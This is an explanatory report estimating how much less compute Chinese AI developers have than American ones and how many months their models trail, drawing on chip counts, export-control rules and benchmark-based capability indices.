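# How far behind a compute deficit puts AI developers who follow the leaders

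## What do "compute deficit" and "capability lag" mean?

A compute deficit is an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's shortage of computing power relative to a competitor. A capability lag is the time by which one developer's AI trails another's. Both terms come up mostly in comparisons of the United States and China. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built the most capable AI models of recent years, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have followed them with far fewer chips.

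### Compute and what it buys

"Compute" is the computing work that goes into building and running AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe it as crucial to both. Analysts measure it by counting either arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), or chips. Because chips differ, analysts convert chip counts into the equivalent number of one standard chip. One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the processing speed of one H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Some newer counts use Nvidia's later B300 as the standard.

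Developers spend compute on three things. The final training run is a single computation, often lasting several months, that produces the model a company releases. Research experiments are the many smaller runs that test whether a new method works, and whether it still works at a larger scale. Serving users means running the finished model each time someone asks it a question. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, attributes most compute spending at AI companies to experiments and finds the same at the small Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, so the final run is usually not the largest item.

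More training compute has meant better models for a fairly plain reason. A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them step by step until the model's outputs fit the training data. Extra compute pays for more parameters, more data or both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the gain with a short equation:

C = k log F + b

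Here C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is the gain from multiplying compute by a given factor, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Llama models from the American company Meta. Each family shared one training recipe. The average k was 0.168, which means that a tenfold increase in compute, with nothing else changed, adds about 0.39 points on their scale. That is a little over a third of the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4, which scores 1.60, and its successor GPT-5, which scores 2.65. The estimate is rough, since k was 0.12 in one family and 0.20 in another.

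Better methods raise b, so the same compute yields more capability. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of compute yields, given the methods and data in use. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that finds a way to reach the same result with half the FLOP has doubled its effective compute without adding chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about sixfold a year, though their range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. Models of AI progress standardly separate more compute from better algorithms, as AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes. Because both contribute, enough algorithmic improvement can in principle make up for a shortage of chips.

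### The compute deficit

The leader at any date is the developer or country with the most capable models. A follower is one that reaches the same level later. The compute deficit, R, is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, so R = 10 means the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute.

The same two developers can have several values of R, depending on which chips are counted. Suppose a leader owns a million H100-equivalents, while a follower owns 50,000 and rents another 50,000 in data centres abroad. R is 20 if we count only the chips each developer owns, and 10 if we count all the chips each can use. Suppose each then trains its best model for a hundred days, the leader on 100,000 chips and the follower on 25,000. If both use their chips equally well, R for that training run is only 4, because the follower has committed a quarter of its chips and the leader a tenth. This leaves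 the follower with 75,000 chips for experiments and users, against the leader's 900,000, a ratio of 12.

Real estimates differ for the same reasons. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both the chips inside the country (legally imported, smuggled and domestically made) and the chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. Leaving out the chips abroad makes the deficit look larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls can affect a whole ecosystem more easily than any individual training run. Because many developers share a country's compute, the national total can also mislead about how much any one company has.

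Even for single runs, R depends on which runs are compared, so a value of R means little unless one knows how it was calculated. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and, speculatively, that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, which gives an R of about 16. Comparing the same Chinese model with Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, raises R to about 120 on an equally speculative estimate. Yet Grok 4 was the weaker of the two American models.

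### The capability lag

The capability lag is the time between when the leader reaches a level of capability and when the follower does. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 distinguishes two kinds of lag in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag is the time from when the leader reached its present level to when the follower will reach it.

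An invented timeline makes the difference visible. The numbers are capability scores of newly released models.

| Month | Leader's new model | Follower's new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 6 | 105 | – |
| 12 | 110 | 105 |
| 21 | – | 110 |

In month 12, the follower releases a model that scores 105. The leader had a model that good in month 6, so the backward-looking lag is six months. But the leader has just reached 110, and the follower will not get there until month 21, so the forward-looking lag is nine months. The two lags would be equal if the follower were improving as fast as the leader, but it is improving more slowly, so the forward-looking lag is longer.

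In month 12, an observer can measure the backward-looking lag but has to forecast the forward-looking lag, which takes assumptions about future chips, talent and methods. Published figures are therefore mostly backward-looking. A reader who takes "six months behind" to mean "will have this in six months" is confusing the two. The forward-looking lag in month 12 equals the backward-looking lag on the day the follower reaches the leader's month-12 level, so when the follower reaches 110, its backward-looking lag will be nine months.

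Most published figures also compare release dates, but companies hold finished models back before releasing them. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it launched on 7 April. scaling01 guesses that longer safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the true gap.

### Why the lag is a range

The scores in the timeline matched exactly, which almost never happens, because developers release models weeks or months apart and scores jump with each release. If the follower's month-12 model had scored 103, its score would have fallen between those of the leader's month-0 and month-6 models. The leader passed 103 at some unobserved point between those two releases, so the lag would be between six and twelve months, and the release dates could not narrow that range.

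Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, was released on 16 July 2026. Its combined score on many tests fell between those of OpenAI models released on 5 February and 5 March, so scaling01 puts its lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI instead takes the best Chinese model available on each day and counts back to the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. This measures the lag from when the leader passed the follower's level, which gives the short end of the range. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and averaging over all days smooths out this rise and fall.

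The alternative is to fit a trend line to each side's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. This uses every such release instead of two neighbouring ones, and it shows whether the lag is growing or shrinking. But the result depends on the shape of curve the analyst chooses, and the line smooths over real changes of pace. For Kimi K3 the trend lines give a lag of 6.1 months, which is outside the bracket. scaling01 prefers the trend but reports both figures, conceding that the trend could put an unusually strong new model at a disadvantage. Reporting both seems right, because the bracket describes a single model while the trend describes a country's record over several years.

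### Putting capability on one scale

All this presupposes a score for capability. The raw material is benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with marked answers, and no single benchmark will do. Models soon score close to full marks on the easy ones, weak models get nothing on the hard ones, and two models have often not taken the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds with the method of Ho and colleagues, joins many benchmarks into one scale. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has one number for its ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them as follows:

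expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes with ability around that point. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. Climbing from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, where it is 0.21. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known results. The search uses no release dates or compute figures, so any relation between the index and either of them is not built in by assumption.

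Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Scores also change when new results come in, because Epoch AI refits everything at once. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in an earlier dataset and 146.5 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

Converting a gap in points into a gap in months requires knowing how fast the developers were improving, and that pace has changed. According to Epoch AI, the best models gained 6 points a year before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since September 2024, the best models have gained 14 points a year. A 7-point gap equals fourteen months at the old pace but six months at the new one, so a follower can fall further behind in points while its lag in months shrinks. Dividing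 the gap by the leader's past pace gives a backward-looking lag, and dividing it by the follower's future pace gives a forward-looking one.

Statistical error affects the lag in the same way. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, a five-point range that equals more than four months of progress at the recent pace, so differences of a few weeks between two lag estimates deserve little attention.

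A deeper objection is that ability is not one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the images. A follower may have caught up in coding and still trail in mathematics. The choice of index can affect the measured lag more than any other choice. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight in its index to coding problems and to tasks that models carry out as agents, and on that index scaling01 puts Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. The ECI is the better guide to general capability because it covers more kinds of task and infers their difficulty from results, but the shorter lag may be more relevant to a buyer who wants a coding assistant.

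### Followers and export controls

The followers include two overlapping groups, Chinese developers and developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, while users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service. Epoch AI found that nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight and the best American ones were closed, so Chinese models and open-weight models have lagged by similar amounts.

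Chinese developers are short of compute partly because of US export controls, which limit which advanced chips, chipmaking tools and remote computing Chinese companies may obtain. The controls on AI chips began in October 2022, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that the government strengthened them in each of the next three years. Money is the other constraint. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

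In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang says the United States has about seven times China's compute and leads by six to nine months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says it has nine times China's compute and leads by a few months. On either estimate, the puzzle is why the lag is only months when the compute deficit is so large.

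## How much less compute do Chinese developers have?

Leading Chinese developers have about a tenth of the compute of leading American ones. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top five American developers average 1.37 million B300-equivalents and the top five Chinese developers average 130,000. That gives an R of about 10, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18.

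Comparing whole countries gives similar figures. Counting the chips inside each country gives an R of 11. Counting the chips that each country's companies use, wherever the chips are, gives a lower 8.1, because Chinese companies rent a lot of capacity abroad. Parrack's ratio of nine and the ratio of seven in Freedom Frequency are on either side of 8.1.

These ratios compare processing speed. Pilz and Khan also compare memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips move data between memory and processor, and find that R is only 6.2. Bandwidth matters most when a model serves users, because the chip must keep rereading the model's parameters from memory as the model generates text, so the deficit is smaller for serving than for training. One likely reason for the smaller gap in bandwidth is the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China with low processing speed and unusually high bandwidth. ChinaTalk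 estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents by processing speed, but ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at serving users.

Compute is also very unevenly spread within China. Seed, the AI research arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance, has about 350,000 B300-equivalents, and DeepSeek has about 35,000. R relative to the American average is about 4 for Seed and 39 for DeepSeek, so an R of 10 is a poor estimate for any particular Chinese company.

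### How analysts count the chips

Analysts can estimate a country's compute from supply, by adding up chip sales, factory output, smuggling and rented capacity. They can also estimate it from demand, by working out how many chips the country's developers would need to train their models and serve their users. In spring 2026, two analysts writing for ChinaTalk each used a different one of these methods, compared results only afterwards, and found that they had both reached roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is encouraging, but the supply estimate's 90% range is still wide, from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

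By Epoch AI's count, the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so China's share would be about a seventh. Even if American companies used all the rest, R would be about 6, or from 3 to 10 across ChinaTalk's range. Pilz and Khan's figure of 8.1 for the end of the year is within that range.

ChinaTalk's supply count has four parts:

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
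|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Chinese-made chips are the next easiest. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of their combined processing speed, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others account for the rest. The quality of these chips is less certain than their number. The conversion to H100-equivalents relies on advertised peak speeds, and ChinaTalk calls it an open question how good Huawei's chips and software are. If they run well below their advertised speed, China has less usable compute than the table suggests. The count also includes chips that have since burnt out.

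The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. An official Chinese speech, which a reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to, provides a partial check. It puts the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs roughly one petaflop (10^15 operations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic, so the official figure equals about 1.6 million H100s if it also uses 16-bit arithmetic.

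Pilz and Khan's figures are compatible with ChinaTalk's national total. A B300 has about 2.5 times the processing speed of an H100, so their top five Chinese developers would together have about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. That leaves over a million of ChinaTalk's total for smaller developers and other users.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in the country.

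The estimate combines two approaches, because smugglers must both divert a chip from the legal supply chain and find a Chinese user for it. To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed the cases in indictments and news reports, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled the total up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. To estimate resale, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese vendors by the likely number of chips each sold in a year, and added chips that bypass vendors. This gave about 700,000.

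The diversion figure is based on few cases. The listed allegations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres appear to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. The figure depends even more on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. There is no direct evidence of the rate for chips.

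A single new case can substantially change estimates of smuggling. After news of the Supermicro case broke, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is higher, at 480,000, mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research company SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An installed H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly a million H100s. The total in H100-equivalents would be higher if many of the chips are Blackwells. A million is in the upper part of Epoch AI's interval, though the SemiAnalysis estimate may include chips that arrived in 2026.

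Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. Chinese customs record server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records sending to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in the Chinese figures. Lawful trade in ordinary servers would produce such a gap too. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

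### Chips rented abroad

Renting is the largest and least certain of the four sources of compute that ChinaTalk counts. A Chinese company can build or lease a data centre in a country such as Malaysia and use its chips over the internet. ChinaTalk added up the known projects, including a large ByteDance cluster that the American company Oracle runs in Johor, and then multiplied the total to allow for unreported ones.

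*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets much wider bounds, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is the roughly 16 million that the main American cloud providers own, minus what American developers rent. That much is unlikely, because it would give Chinese companies more than half of the world's AI compute. But the providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so nobody outside the companies, including ChinaTalk, can rule out a figure well above one million.

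What Chinese companies can do with these chips is also disputed. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use them for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This objection seems weak for a single large site, since the chips exchange data mostly with each other during training and their distance from the engineers matters little. It is stronger where the rented chips are spread across many small sites. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a greater obstacle.

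### What the export controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, has restricted these sources one after another. Its October 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. The rules stopped legal sales of the A100, the standard training chip at the time. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but almost the same processing speed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them in a year. In October 2023 BIS banned those chips too and tightened the limit on processing speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which it sold in China until BIS required a licence for it in April 2025.

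Each of these steps cut off new legal purchases almost at once, but Chinese companies kept the chips they already had and gained more reason to smuggle and rent others. The US government lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but Epoch AI reports that by then China had its own doubts about the chip and later restricted imports.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would license sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. According to IFP, the H200's processing performance is almost ten times the control threshold, and it contains the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. One H200 therefore counts as one H100-equivalent. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those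 exports would also more than double ChinaTalk's total, which leaves out H200 orders because they were held up by regulatory uncertainty at the time of the count. The licences could shrink the deficit faster than any other change in the rules, but only if both governments let large shipments through.

Renting computing capacity remained legal throughout. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap in the controls to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS repeated this in 2014. An interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

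Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of Pilz and Khan's estimate of DeepSeek's compute. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster into connected halves. Many small, unconnected sites could still stay below the threshold but would be of little use for large training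 runs.

The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely transit points for smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, and so are the recommendation systems of online shops and social media (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A third part of the rule tightens the checks on factories outside China that make or package advanced chips for Chinese designers. This affects China's own chip supply, but only the part that depends on foreign factories, and it applies to new orders.

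Rented capacity could shrink soonest. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions," which would mainly threaten their supply of new chips. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has already told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that banks have put loans on hold, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays the company's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

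By a rough calculation, the rule could at most raise an R of 8.1 to about 13 in the short run. That would happen if Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, which make up about 36% of ChinaTalk's total, and replaced none. The real effect should be smaller, because some data centres will get licences, and Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The companies might also train models at home and use foreign chips to serve users.

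### Whole budgets and single training runs

All these ratios compare stocks of chips, but a single training run uses only a small part of a stock. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the run would take about 120,000 chip-days, or 12 days on 10,000 H100s.

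Even a much larger training run is feasible. The speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.9 million chip-days. DeepSeek's 35,000 B300-equivalents could do this in about three weeks if they were all in one place and weren't also running experiments or serving users. Newer American models may have used more compute, but the example supports RAND's view that export controls constrain an ecosystem more than a single run.

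Chinese developers do not seem to close the gap in single runs by neglecting their other uses of compute. R is about 16 between Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5, which is larger than the ratio of 10 between the average budgets of the top five developers on each side. The comparison is loose, because the budget of Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2 Thinking, may be well below the Chinese average.

It is unclear whether either ratio has grown since 2023. According to ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese customers had legally bought about 220,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2023, before large-scale smuggling and before Huawei's current chips went into production. The stock inside China has since grown roughly eightfold, to about 1.8 million. The national deficit has widened only if the American stock grew faster than that. The ratios of seven, 8.1 and nine cannot show a trend because they all date from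 the last months of 2026 and come from different methods. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found Chinese hardware catching up on several measures of processing and data transfer, but better chips do not close the gap if China makes too few.

The evidence for single runs is even weaker, because R varies so much depending on which two models are compared that a trend based on a few pairs would mean little.

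## How far behind have Chinese and open-weight models been?

The best public Chinese models have usually been four to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed by an average of seven months on the ECI since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch AI gives an average lag of four months.

Four months looks low, and five or six is probably a fairer figure for early 2026. The open-weight models averaged 8 points below the best closed ones, which is about seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Single releases also give longer lags. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 with a score of 148.2, a level OpenAI had passed with GPT-5 nearly six months earlier. Kimi K2.6 came out in April, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed its level. Part of the difference may come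 from how near-ties are counted. GLM-5.1, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), scored 149.9 in April against 150.0 for GPT-5. It was eight months behind on a strict count, but less than five if the two scores are treated as equal.

Eight points is a large gap. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of a model's "time horizon", which the research organisation METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If that relation still holds, the leaders' time horizon is about three times as long.

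### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leaders, at roughly the level of GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI's method resembles the ECI but scores single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It also leaves out the slope, so the chance of success depends only on the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five fields, gave each field equal weight, and drew trend lines through each country's record-setting models. Each 400-point increase on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

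The gap depended heavily on the field. On a set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a set of hacking challenges, the scores were 32% and 71%, and on abstract puzzles, they were 46% and 79%.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose, however, V4 Pro was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI committed to its own benchmarks before it saw the results, though it might still be suspected of bias towards finding a longer lag, since it belongs to the department that writes the export controls. Its decision to weight fields equally is also a judgement, and giving mathematics more weight would have shortened the lag.

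In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as close to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old, and its hacking ability as close to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 70 hacking tasks of its own and also found GLM-5.2 four months behind. AISI found V4 Pro five months behind, level with Opus 4.5.

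The shortest lags come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the pseudonymous yaroslavvb matches each record-setting open-weight model with the earliest closed model that has the same score on that index. By this measure, V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

| Yardstick | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all fields | about 8 months | about 6 months |
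| AISI, hacking | 5 months | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | about 2 months | – |

The two models came out only about two months apart. Between April and June, the lag behind the leaders shrank on CAISI's tests but grew on the Artificial Analysis index. Any claim that China is catching up or falling back over a few months therefore needs to use the same measure for the start and end of the period, and preferably more than one.

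### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come closest to the American leaders as of July 2026. It came out a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that the model still trails both overall. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 counted that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics among the 35.

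K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index and ranked third (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It placed above Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and below Fable 5, which was 37 days old. The estimated lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months is based only on those two ages. A trend line through the index's history gives a lag of 2.9 months.

K3's lag is 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, or 6.1 months by the trend. scaling01 calculated K3's score from the first few results available and got 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's scores from that spring, that interval runs from about GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The lag could therefore be about three to seven months, a wider range than 4.4 to 5.3 suggests.

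K3 did worst in advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old. K3 was stronger at hacking. CAISI and AISI tested it jointly and found it better than GLM-5.2, which suggests a lag of no more than about five months.

These results are compatible because they concern different skills. K3 was very good at the coding and agent tasks that dominated the Artificial Analysis index. The best estimate of its lag in general ability is about five months, but in mathematics it was more than seven months behind.

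### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot opened its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to paying users on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Willison noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and no open-weight model had ranked so high against the leaders before. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

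Six weeks later, K3.1 Pro looked further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind on 3 December. A day later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index. The gap had been three points in October.

A lag of three months and a deficit of 11 or 12 points can both be right. Raschka used the Progress Index, a separate Artificial Analysis scale meant for comparing models over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on it, a level Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The 93-day lag is counted from that date and doesn't reflect how far the leaders have moved since. By 3 December, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368, so even on the Progress Index the three-month lag coincided with a large deficit of 31 points. If Moonshot needs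 more than three months to gain those points, the forward-looking lag will be longer than the backward-looking one.

Artificial Analysis had also changed the tests around the end of October, when it replaced its Intelligence Index with a fifth version made up of nine benchmarks. It now gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Some of the tasks are private, including 657 business workflows and a set of office projects that each last several simulated weeks.

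An earlier revision of the Intelligence Index shows how much new tests can matter. In July, K3 was three points behind Fable 5. On version 4.3, K3 scored 44 and Fable 5 scored 50, according to results that The Code reproduced, so the gap had doubled. K3's gap to GPT-5.6 Sol grew only from two points to three, so the new tests favoured Fable 5 in particular. For this reason, Raschka (2026) warns against comparing scores across versions. The growth from three points to 11 or 12 reflects both new tests and a new leader, so it can't all be attributed to Moonshot falling further behind in six weeks.

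Raschka's figures also cast doubt on whether compute explains the whole lag. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro. Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud providers and is not short of chips.

### Training towards the tests

Developers can train a model on problems similar to those in the benchmarks the public watches, which raises its scores more than its usefulness. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a mild form of this practice is standard across the industry, and many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. The practice hardly changes the measured lag if leaders and followers do it equally, but it makes published lags too short if followers do it more. *GLM-5.3* suggests that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because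 its scores affect its share price.

CAISI's coding tests offer a way to look for the effect. SWE-Bench Verified is public, and its problems come from well-known software projects. PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, is CAISI's own and has never been published.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
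| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

The Chinese models are four or five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 16 to 18 points behind on PortBench, which is private. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows the same pattern, so these results are weak evidence that Chinese developers made a special effort to inflate their scores. Training towards the public test could produce this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that PortBench separates strong models from middling ones better. Either way, the public test makes the lag look too short.

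There is some evidence on the other side. In July K3 took first place, with 53%, on AutomationBench-AA, the test built from the 657 private business workflows. Still, when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in September, it said it had added private test sets "to prevent gaming".

The way testers run a model can also distort the measured lag. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it, so a generic prompt would have made the lag look longer. CAISI also switched off the outer safeguards on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for its tests of ability. Ordinary users have those safeguards on, and the American models may refuse some of their requests, so CAISI's measured lag is longer than the lag in what the public can use, especially in hacking.

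### Unreleased models and release dates

Published lags understate the leaders' lead because they leave out models that the leaders have not yet released. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company's staff could use from late February 2026. Fable 5, which scaling01 puts at almost the same ECI score, followed on 9 June. If a follower reaches that level, its lag will be three and a half months shorter when measured from Fable 5 than when measured from February.

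However, a stronger model in private use does not necessarily change a backward-looking lag. K3 scored well below Mythos Preview, so its backward-looking lag starts when an American company first had a model at K3's level. Mythos Preview matters more for the forward-looking lag, because it shows how much further a follower has to go.

The distortion may be large for K3.1 Pro. In July scaling01 presumed that Anthropic had already finished training Fable 5.1, which was released on 1 September. K3.1 Pro became available on 23 October, 52 days after that release. If Fable 5.1 already existed in mid-July, the gap was about 100 days or more. Moonshot must also have finished K3.1 Pro some time before October, which offsets part of the difference.

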